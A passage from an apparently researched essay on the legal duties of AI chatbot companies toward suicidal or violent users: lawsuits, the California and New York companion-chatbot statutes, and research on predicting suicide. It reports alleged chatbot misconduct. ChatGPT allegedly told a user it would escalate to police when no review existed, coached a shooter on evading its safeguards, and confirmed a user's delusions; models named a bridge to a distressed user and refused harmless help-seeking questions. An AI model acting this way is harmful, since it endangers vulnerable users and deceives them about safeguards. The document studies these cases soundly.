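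Carrier's lawyers argue that OpenAI should have brought in a human because of the number of statements Alice made, even where individual replies were acceptable. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, had stored her suicidal thoughts. If so, OpenAI can't easily argue that the model had access to only one conversation at a time.

Unlike the other two families, Joshua Enneking's mother alleges that ChatGPT told her son the company would escalate his chat for police intervention if he described an imminent plan, according to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. He allegedly spent hours providing those details on the day he died in August 2025, but nobody came. His mother's lawyers say that no system of human review existed.

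American courts sometimes impose a duty on a person who promises protection, if someone relies on the promise and is harmed as a result. Enneking's allegation would fit that rule well, although the claims her lawyers list are for defective design, negligence, failure to warn, unfair business practices and encouraging a suicide. If Joshua's last messages were as his mother describes them, a reader would not have had to infer that his life was in danger.

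### When automated flags piled up

In March 2026 a father sued Google for strict liability and negligence over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. He alleges that his son was in a kind of romantic relationship with Google's chatbot, Gemini, and that it encouraged him to kill himself so they could be together. As Lior recounts the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. Google allegedly never restricted the account, even after Gavalas uploaded pictures of knives and a video in which he wept and told the chatbot he loved it.

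Thirty-eight flags on one account are weaker evidence than they seem, because the flags aren't independent. If a user is writing a violent novel, for example, a classifier can make the same mistake every time. "Sensitive content" is also a broad label. But a person could probably have found out whether there was real danger by reading a few of the conversations, and each further flag made it harder to justify not looking.

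In the Restatement's terms, a flag arguably gives the company "reason to know" even if nobody reads it, because the company already has the result of its own test and doesn't have to look for new information. The Raines could make the same argument about the 377 messages, but they need it less because their son had said so much outright.

### When employees reviewed the account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

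OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it because her messages did not meet its threshold for a report. Lior describes that threshold as requiring evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

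Claims by victims and their families had grown to 37 by September 2026 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia has also sued, asserting that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province also alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*).

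People at OpenAI had looked at this account, so the company can hardly deny actual knowledge of the messages that led to the ban. The parties disagree about what those messages implied and whether the law required anyone to act on them.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes the motions, in which the company said that the shooting raised questions about the province's own police, schools, mental health treatment and gun laws. The choice of country could matter a great deal, because a court applying British Columbia law would not be bound by *Tarasoff* or California's statute.

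OpenAI's second defense is that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). This wording closely follows California's 1985 statute. OpenAI is arguing both that it is not a therapist and that even a therapist would have no such duty without a serious threat against an identifiable person. A court that accepted the second argument could avoid deciding the first, unless the chats turn out to name a victim. Washington State's rule would help OpenAI much less, because under it a jury may consider victims whom the patient never mentioned.

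OpenAI also defends the chatbot's conduct, saying that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. According to OpenAI, after a series of safe replies she complained about the newer updates and said she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. But the magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards. If the plaintiffs prove that, they can argue that OpenAI was not a bystander. The refusals could also count against OpenAI, since they show how often its own system treated her requests as ones it should not answer.

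### When there were mainly questions to go on

OpenAI is being sued over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known about his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Its defense is roughly that a company has only implicit cues to go on when a gunman asks a chatbot for information but never announces an attack.

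"Could not have known" is a denial of both actual and constructive knowledge. This denial is more plausible here than in the Raine case, because hunters, students and crime writers ask many of the questions that a future gunman might. It is a better answer to the charge that OpenAI should have called the police than to the charge that ChatGPT helped. On the second charge, a jury might have to decide only whether a careful company would have let its product give those answers, regardless of who was asking.

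OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. The widow replied in October 2026 that the amendment can't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### What judges have decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a suit in a Florida federal court over a teenager's suicide. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. In May 2025 the judge let wrongful death, consumer protection and other claims go ahead and dismissed one for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports.

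On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The ruling therefore shows that such a suit can proceed past this stage, which was far from certain beforehand, but not that the company did anything wrong. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence.

*Lyons v. OpenAI* (2026) is more relevant to the question of knowledge. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother in Connecticut and then himself. The administrator of his estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his paranoid beliefs for months, including the belief that his mother was trying to kill him. His mother's estate had sued separately in a California state court, and OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the two cases were so similar.

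Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to let OpenAI avoid the federal claims. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that a failure to warn depends on the defendants' knowledge, "actual or constructive", of the risk. He distinguished the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself from the risk that he would hurt his mother, which may differ. Seeborg was deciding where the case should proceed, not whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. But his distinction could affect many cases, since a company that should have foreseen that a delusional user might die by suicide will argue that it could not have foreseen a killing.

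Judge Stephen Murphy brought 12 of the California state suits together in February 2026, in a proceeding called JCCP 5431. They include the suits by the Raines, Enneking's mother and the estate of Soelberg's mother. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and the bank that represents the estate opposed it. Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026) put the cases on hold until a judge was assigned to them, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. It did not decide any question of duty or knowledge. When the families' lawyers asked the court to bring the cases together, they said they expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in all eight of the original cases, so one ruling on duty could affect many families.

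On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on secrecy in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, refusing to keep Van Rootselaar's chats entirely sealed and allowing only narrow redactions. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, companies will find it harder to cite that law as a reason for not telling the police.

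According to The Canadian Press, Corley also said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. On that view, the trial would be as much about what the chatbot wrote to her as about OpenAI not making the call.

States have also sued OpenAI. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits. Many of the accusations resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas followed with a suit under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A consumer protection case usually depends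 on how a company designed and described its product, so Texas may be able to win without proving that OpenAI should have recognized danger to any particular user.

### What the chatbot statutes require

Before most of these rulings, two states had written rules for how chatbot companies must handle suicidal users. California's SB 243 passed the legislature in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Under the law as enacted, a company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide,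 or self-harm."

From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation. They must measure ideation with evidence-based methods. A user injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, address it, and refer the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. New York defines a companion more narrowly than California does, as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company whose general assistant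 is used mostly for recipes and cover letters could argue that the assistant is not a companion, and would have a better chance of succeeding in New York than in California.

Both laws depend on what a user expresses, and neither requires a company to infer danger from a lost job, bad sleep and a dog that needs a home. The invented user never says that they are thinking of suicide, so the duty to refer them might never arise. The insurance question on day 19 is a borderline case in California, where the duty can arise when a user "expresses" suicide, though it is unclear how that differs from expressing suicidal ideation. New York's phrase "reasonable efforts" leaves more room to argue that indirect expressions count, because a protocol that detects only the word "suicide" may not be a reasonable effort.

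The California legislature used a knowledge standard elsewhere in SB 243. A company must remind a user to take breaks, and tell them they are talking to an AI, if it "knows" that the user is a minor. That wording appears to require actual knowledge, so a company that only should have guessed that a user was a minor could argue that these duties never applied.

The laws also require only a modest response. Neither obliges a company to tell the family, call the police or have a person read the conversation, and neither covers threats to other people or untreated illness. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, and Carrier's lawyers acknowledge that it gave Alice a crisis number the day before she died. If those accounts are accurate, ChatGPT repeatedly took the main step that these laws prescribe, and the families object to everything else it did. Besides damages,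 British Columbia seeks an order that would go beyond the statutes by changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

### Lior's case for a narrow duty

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes that courts apply a version of the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies. The duty would apply to interactions that a company's automated systems have already flagged as potentially dangerous. Depending on the case, the company might restrict the account, alert the authorities or contact someone the user had named in advance. She would consider extending the duty to cover users who may harm themselves, and the user's age would affect whom the company should tell.

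She has two main arguments for it. The first is that a duty to protect would let courts ask a familiar negligence question, whether the company should have stepped in once it had enough warning. Courts could then avoid some of the hard problems of product law, such as whether a chatbot is a product and how to prove a defect in a system nobody can fully explain. The duty would also direct attention to the people who review flagged conversations, whose decisions a jury can understand.

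Lior's second argument is that disclosure should be easier to justify for an AI company than for a therapist. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional duty of confidentiality to the patient, whereas AI companies owe their users weaker duties of this kind.

The argument about confidentiality is the weaker of the two, because people decide whether to confide based on what they expect to happen to their words, whatever the law says. A user who learns that a chatbot company may call the police could stop confiding, as Justice Clark feared patients would.

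Lior raises several objections herself. Trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's moderators have less expertise. Violent talk is so common online that a company would raise many false alarms, some with serious consequences for the user's liberty. Poddar's victim was easy to identify, but many users who write about violence name nobody, so it may be unclear whom the company should protect. A therapist has a limited number of patients, while an AI company holds the private conversations of millions of people, so a broad duty could lead to mass surveillance and give governments access to the results.

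She answers most of these by keeping the duty narrow. Tumbler Ridge is a fairly simple case for her because classifiers flagged the account and people then reviewed it. Gavalas's case would probably qualify too, on the facts his father alleges. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI in effect flatly rejects such a duty, at least where no one has threatened an identifiable person. Companies can also cite the California Supreme Court's decision in *Nally*, which held that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to act on it.

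The narrowness of Lior's duty leaves users like the invented one less protected. The duty is close to a reason-to-know rule, because it begins with information that the company's systems have already flagged. A classifier might flag the insurance question, but it would probably miss the notice about the dog and the goodbye. The company also chooses what its classifier looks for and how high a score must be to count, so it would partly set the limits of its own legal duty. Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness, but a company that sets a high threshold in good faith is not willfully blind, so a court would need another standard to decide whether the threshold was reasonable.

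## How well clinicians and statistical tools predict suicide

Courts judge psychiatrists by what a competent colleague would have recognized, and a family's lawyer could argue that a company holding millions of private conversations should do at least as well. But that standard can't require more than psychiatrists can do, and two justices in *Tarasoff* doubted that psychiatrists could predict violence. Decades of research mostly support a similar doubt about predicting deaths by suicide. The research gives much less reason to doubt that a person can recognize someone in crisis now.

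### Risk factors and risk groups

A risk factor is anything associated with a higher rate of suicide, such as a past attempt, depression or hopelessness. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Each study measured such factors and then followed people to see who later had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or died by suicide. The factors predicted all of these outcomes only slightly better than chance. No broad category of factor did much better than the rest, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years.

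Risk factors are still related to suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) gives an example from more than 80,000 people who reported how often in the past two weeks they had thought of being dead or of hurting themselves. Over the next four years, about 1 in 3,000 of those who answered "not at all" died by suicide, compared with 10 in 3,000 of those who had such thoughts almost every day. The risk was ten times as high in the second group, but 99.7% of that group did not die by suicide during that time. A difference of that size is useful for planning services for 80,000 people, but it is little help in predicting what will happen to any one of them.

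Franklin and colleagues noted that studies had rarely examined several risk factors together. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that each used two or more factors to separate a high-risk group from everyone else. The studies covered 315,309 people who were psychiatric patients or had recently harmed themselves, and 3,114 of them died by suicide. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others.

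The high-risk and lower-risk groups clearly differed, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the suicides were in the lower-risk group. If a hospital gave extra help only to high-risk patients, nearly half of those who later died by suicide would not receive it.

The predictions may have been better than these results suggest, because staff probably gave some high-risk patients more care and prevented some deaths. But Large and colleagues also found signs that studies with stronger results were more likely to be published, which may have made the predictions look better than they were. Results varied so much between studies that the pooled figures are only a rough guide to what any one hospital should expect.

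### Scales and algorithms

Many hospitals assess suicide risk with scales that turn a patient's answers or history into a score. In *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017) set a fairly low standard for these scales, requiring a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 50%. They excluded 14 of the 35 studies they found because of a high risk of bias. The other 21 covered 15 scales, none of which met the standard.

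The Manchester Self-Harm Rule flagged 97% of the people who later attempted suicide, but it also flagged 80% of those who did not. Another scale, SAD PERSONS, flagged only 3% of those who made no attempt, but it missed 85% of those who did.

For some scales, part of the problem was a lack of data. A scale measuring suicidal thoughts at their worst flagged 80% of the patients who later died by suicide and ruled out 78% of the others, which is close to passing. But that result was based on only 30 deaths, and the true sensitivity could be as low as 61%. The Columbia scale, which has five levels of suicidal ideation, had been tested in only one small study of adequate quality, in adolescents. Runeson and colleagues searched for studies only up to December 2014, so their review isn't enough to judge how good the Columbia scale is.

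*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models classified people well overall, but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people they flagged died by suicide.

Suicide is rare even among people at raised risk, so a model can identify a group that accounts for many suicides even though few people in that group die by suicide. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon and colleagues, 2018) describes a model built from health records and depression questionnaires. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of later suicides. But only 0.26% of the patients with those scores, or about 1 in 385, died by suicide within 90 days. About 5.4% attempted suicide in that time, so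 a high score was much more likely to be followed by an attempt than by a death.

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and judged the algorithms no better than the older scales. They also explain why some published results look so good. If researchers compare 500 people who died by suicide with 500 who did not, a flag is often right because half the people in the sample are cases, a far higher proportion than in any clinic.

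Spittal and colleagues calculated the results of a hypothetical algorithm that was ten times as likely to flag people who would go on to harm or kill themselves as people who would not. In the general population, 0.1% of the people it flagged would die by suicide within a year. Among patients already treated in hospital for self-harm, 66% of those it flagged would harm themselves again. The algorithm is equally good in both groups, and the percentages differ only because repeat self-harm among these patients is much more common than suicide in the general population.

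Some researchers think that low predictive values matter less than critics suppose. Velupillai, Hadlaczky and colleagues point out in *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* (2019) that an automated model could save many lives if it reduced risk even slightly across a large population. This is a fair argument for responding to a weak flag with help that is harmless and easy to provide, but it doesn't make the flag a good reason to believe that a particular person is about to die.

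### Testing clinical judgement

Clinicians reasonably object to the research on single risk factors because they never judge a patient on one factor. A psychiatrist may notice that a patient sounds flatter than last week and know that his divorce hearing is on Thursday. Teismann and colleagues accept that this limits how far Franklin's results apply to practice. The studies in Large's review don't fully address the objection either, because they combined factors by formula and did not test the informal judgement that clinicians use every day.

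Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, compared ways of sorting people by suicide risk. Ten of their 102 samples relied on clinical judgement. In these, the odds of suicide were 4.7 times as high among people whom clinicians had placed in the higher-risk group as among the rest, almost the same as the 4.8 that Large and colleagues found for combinations of risk factors. For machine learning, the 2021 paper found a figure of 11.6, but the estimates were so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

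Clinicians failed to identify 69% of the patients who later harmed themselves, according to a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues cited in *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*. That outcome includes self-harm without any wish to die, which may have different warning signs. In a study by Randall and colleagues, clinicians were moderately good at predicting suicide attempts but no better than chance at predicting deaths.

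The most informative comparison is *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022), which studied 1,818 adults who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems. Before each patient left, the treating clinician estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within one month and within six. The patient also spent about 25 minutes answering questions on a tablet, and an algorithm estimated the risk from the patient's medical records. The researchers then used surveys and records to find out who had attempted suicide. After adjusting for patients they had lost touch with, they estimated that about 13% had done so within a month.

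The area under the curve measures how well each method predicted suicide attempts. It is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For attempts within a month, the clinicians' assessments scored 0.67, the medical records 0.71 and the patients' own answers 0.76. At six months, the clinicians' assessments scored 0.60 and the patients' answers 0.77.

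The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians. The researchers asked them how likely an attempt was if the patient went untreated, but counted attempts among patients who may well have had treatment. A clinician who correctly saw danger and arranged good care could look mistaken. The study also took place in a single hospital, and about 40% of the patients did not complete the one-month survey. But these problems probably don't explain the whole gap, since they affected the patients' answers too.

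The clinicians' objection is therefore right about the single-factor studies, but it doesn't show that clinical judgement is reliable. In direct tests, clinicians predict attempts and self-harm somewhat better than chance, and there is little sign that they can tell which patients will die. Nock's results suggest that asking patients more questions would improve predictions. A model using medical records and 20 of the patients' answers flagged 29% of the patients, who made 65% of the attempts in the following month. Nearly a third of the flagged patients made an attempt that month, a far higher share than in most of this research, partly because attempts were so common among the patients studied.

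### The problem with shorter deadlines

Most of the figures so far cover months or years, but a clinician deciding whether to send someone home, or a company deciding whether to call the police, needs to know about tonight or the coming week. The positive predictive value is usually lower over these shorter periods, because fewer people die by suicide in a week than in a year. If a patient dies three months after a warning, the warning counts as a false alarm in any study that stops after a week.

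Teismann and colleagues illustrate this with patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, one of the groups at highest risk. They combined published suicide rates with the sensitivity and specificity from Large's review.

| Time since discharge | Share of patients who die by suicide | False alarms for each correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.008% | About 4,600 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | About 660 |
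| 1 month | 0.17% | About 220 |
| 3 months | 0.28% | About 135 |
| 1 year | 0.48% | About 77 |

These numbers were calculated by assuming that clinicians are no better at predicting a death one day ahead than five years ahead. That may be too pessimistic, because some signs, such as a goodbye note, point to danger in the next few hours, whereas a past attempt raises someone's risk for years. One of the models that Velupillai and colleagues describe, trained on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, became more accurate as the suicide attempt drew nearer. But a sign would have to be extremely specific to overcome a base rate of 0.008%. Large and colleagues also found no studies that followed patients for less than a month, so this research doesn't show how well clinicians predict a death within days.

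### What NICE tells clinicians to do instead

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, told clinicians in its 2022 guideline on self-harm (NG225) not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or further self-harm. It also told them not to use those categories to decide whom to treat or discharge.

Labeling a patient either low-risk or high-risk can do harm. A patient labeled low-risk may get little or no follow-up, although nearly half of the suicides in Large's review occurred in the lower-risk groups. A high-risk label can delay treatment for trauma, restrict a patient's freedom or shut them out of some services. Teismann and colleagues stress that most patients labeled high-risk would never have died by suicide. Lundahl (2025), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, adds that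 the high-risk label often leads to compulsory admission. She cites research suggesting that admission itself makes some patients more suicidal, though the effect of a hospital stay is hard to separate from that of the crisis that led to it.

NICE expects staff to plan care using a "risk formulation" instead of a score. The formulation describes the patient's history, strengths, difficulties and present state, but does not give a numerical estimate of their chance of dying. For example, it might record that a patient's worst nights follow phone calls from her former husband, and that she is willing to stay with her sister.

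Lundahl objects that a formulation relies on the same risk factors as the scales it replaces, and that staff may use it in the same way. She may be right that some will. But knowing about the phone calls and the sister helps a clinician whatever the patient's chance of dying, which isn't true of a score. Spittal and colleagues likewise recommend that every patient whom a hospital treats for self-harm should get a needs assessment, treatment for any risk factors that can be changed, and aftercare shown to work.

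Some evidence supports this approach. A mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with an assessment of patients' needs and the severity of their suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues report that the change was associated with a 35% reduction in patients returning after another suicide attempt. The result is encouraging, but we can't tell from it which part of the new approach helped.

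### Recognizing a crisis that is already happening

Suppose a woman intends to kill herself tonight, but a friend happens to phone and she lives for another forty years. If a clinician had flagged her, the warning would count as a false alarm in a study that counts deaths, even though she was in a crisis when the friend called.

The studies by Large, Belsher and others measure how often a flagged person later dies, not how often a clinician wrongly thinks that a patient has suicidal thoughts, a plan or an intent to act today. Clinicians can often check for a present crisis by asking the patient, while they can check a prediction of death only by waiting. The patient's answer is useful even if the patient would have survived anyway.

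In other branches of medicine, doctors examine and treat symptoms such as chest pain according to how serious they are, without first calculating who will die. Teismann and colleagues describe a similar approach to suicide, in which the clinician asks how frequent and intense the suicidal thoughts are, whether the patient can control them, and how close the patient has come to acting on them. Patients whose answers indicate a more severe problem get more care.

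The distinction doesn't remove the need for prediction altogether. Teismann and colleagues concede that most severely suicidal patients will not die in the near future, and that some of those who do die will have seemed less ill. A clinician can offer a severely suicidal patient more support without a forecast, but detaining the patient is much harder to justify without one. The term "imminent risk" also combines the two tasks. A desire to die, an intent to act and access to means are facts about the present, while the judgement that someone may act within hours or days is a forecast.

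Crisis-line staff judge suicide risk every day, but little research has examined how well they do it. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 491 reports from 132 staff at eight US centers on callers they had judged to be at imminent risk. Staff got the caller to work with them on staying safe on 76.4% of the calls.

This shows that many people whom staff believe to be at imminent risk will still accept help, which matters when choosing a response. It can't show how accurate the staff were, because the sample contains only callers they had judged to be at imminent risk and leaves out anyone they missed. The staff also wrote the reports themselves.

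*Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed callers whom staff at a suicide prevention hotline in China had rated as high-risk. Of the 1,656 callers whom researchers managed to reach again, 278 (16.8%) carried out a suicidal act within a year. The true share may be higher, because callers who had reported strong suicidal intent were harder to reach. But a year-long follow-up is a poor test of whether someone was in crisis during the call, and the figure doesn't include lower-risk callers for comparison.

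Trained people can at least agree on what they hear. In *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, researchers counted a call as imminent risk if the caller said yes to three questions: whether they were thinking of suicide, had a plan, and had the means. Six psychologists who did not know the original ratings then rated calls again using the Columbia scale. Their agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But the callers had answered direct questions, so the psychologists were largely interpreting explicit cues. They might have agreed much less about indirect cues, such as a caller mentioning a lost job and a dog that needs a home.

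### When people do not say

Asking about suicidal thoughts works only if people answer truthfully. Teismann and colleagues cite a review in which roughly 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior had not told others about them. A few days before he died, Tang, the Harvard student, denied having any suicidal thoughts.

The 50 to 60% is not an estimate of how many people deny such thoughts just before dying. Someone may say nothing for years and then answer honestly when a doctor asks, or talk openly for years and then deny everything in the last week because by then they don't want anyone to stop them. Runeson's review includes a study of more than 84,000 patients who answered a written question about thoughts of death or self-harm. About a fifth of the 46 who later died by suicide had given answers too mild to count as a warning. Some of those answers may have been true when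 the patients gave them.

Suicidal thoughts can also come and go quickly. Teismann and colleagues cite surveys in which 11 to 17% of respondents said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt. If they remembered correctly, even an honest answer on the morning of the attempt would have given no warning. If someone denies having suicidal thoughts, that is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, especially a few days later, though a listener can learn a lot about their present state if they say yes.

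Nock and colleagues note earlier research in which patients often disclosed more sensitive information to a computer questionnaire than to a clinician. People might likewise tell an assistant things they would not tell a doctor, although chatting with a commercial product is quite different from filling in a hospital form.

How well anyone can predict suicide affects what a family can reasonably say a company should have known. Teismann and colleagues note that the law typically expects clinicians to assess a patient carefully, not to predict suicide. If AI companies face a similar standard, they can fairly argue that nobody could have predicted a particular death months ahead. That argument is weak against the Raines' claim, because their son allegedly stated the danger outright. When the invented user asks about life insurance and suicide on day 19, any clinician could ask whether the user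 is thinking of suicide, even though none could say whether the user will be alive in a month.

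## What a conversation reveals about suicide risk and what models notice

An assistant needs a reason to ask the question a clinician would ask on day 19, and it has to find that reason in what the user has typed. Some kinds of message give a much better reason than others.

### Plain statements and figures of speech

When someone writes explicitly that they want to die, the most likely explanation is usually that they mean it to some degree. The main alternative is that they are exaggerating. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese group chats about suicide, and two of its examples show that single words can mislead. In one, a member talks of dying and suicide, but a friend's reply shows that she has just lost a game, and psychologists rated her risk as low. In the other, a member uses slang for drugs and talks only of wanting to "leave", but the surrounding messages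 describe life as meaningless, and the psychologists rated the risk as high.

An explicit statement can also be a lyric, a quotation or a memory. A user who writes that they wanted to die when they were fifteen has disclosed something important about their past, but has not said that they want to die now.

Explicit statements also differ in severity. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist graded 516 posts from a Reddit forum on suicide into four levels. The lowest level covers passing mentions, such as concern for somebody else. The second covers hopelessness and vague thoughts of death, and the third covers active suicidal thoughts with signs of action, such as looking into means. The highest covers a recent or imminent attempt, a written note or a goodbye. Two other psychiatrists graded 20 of the posts, and no two raters differed by more than one level on any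 post. Trained readers seem able to grade this kind of text consistently, though 20 posts is a small sample and people who post on such a forum tend to be open about why they are there.

Models respond fairly well to explicit statements of suicidal ideation. In an evaluation that Peart and colleagues cite, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 replied appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

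### A loss followed by a question about means

Job loss and questions about bridges are both common, but a user who mentions losing a job and then immediately asks for a list of tall bridges is more worrying than either alone. The job loss suggests a suicidal motive for the question, and the user has offered no other. The user may still have a harmless reason, such as taking up photography with unexpected free time, but that would better explain a question about beautiful bridges than one that selects them by height alone.

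Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, put the bridge question to GPT-4o and four versions of Meta's Llama. It was one of ten prompts, two for each of five psychiatric symptoms, which they wrote with the help of a psychiatrist on the team. A reply to the bridge question passed only if it named no bridges. The models responded appropriately to the two prompts about suicidal ideation around 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists scored 93%, but that figure covers all five symptoms, so the two aren't directly comparable.

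In one trial, GPT-4o said it was sorry, suggested contacting a mental health professional and then named a bridge. The model had evidently responded to the distress, but the reply failed because it answered the question anyway, which better detection of distress would not have prevented. The test also had no harmless version of the prompt, such as the same question from someone just hired by an engineering firm, so a model that refused to discuss bridges with anybody would have passed every time.

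Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues studied which questions about suicide chatbots will answer. Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated the risk of each question, McBain explained in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). In October 2024, the researchers put each of the 30 questions 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. None of the three directly answered a question in the very-high-risk group, which included requests for instructions. But ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions, nearly the same as its 73% for low-risk ones.

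Many of the high-risk questions were indirect, such as which means of suicide are most often fatal, which could be a request for a statistic or for advice. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, note that the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between the very-low-risk questions and the low-, medium- and high-risk ones. The models recognized the extremes but treated the levels between them much alike. ChatGPT was reluctant to answer some harmless questions about where a suicidal person could find help.

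McBain's team measured whether a question was dangerous to answer, not whether the person asking was in danger. A public health student and a suicidal user can type the same words. The researchers asked each question on its own and listed the lack of longer conversations among the study's limitations (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*). Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

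### Goodbyes and other preparations

The psychiatrist in Krishnan's study put goodbyes in the most severe category, alongside written notes. He was grading posts from a suicide forum, where readers already know roughly what a goodbye is likely to mean. A user who says goodbye to a general-purpose assistant may only be ending the conversation after finishing a task, such as writing a CV.

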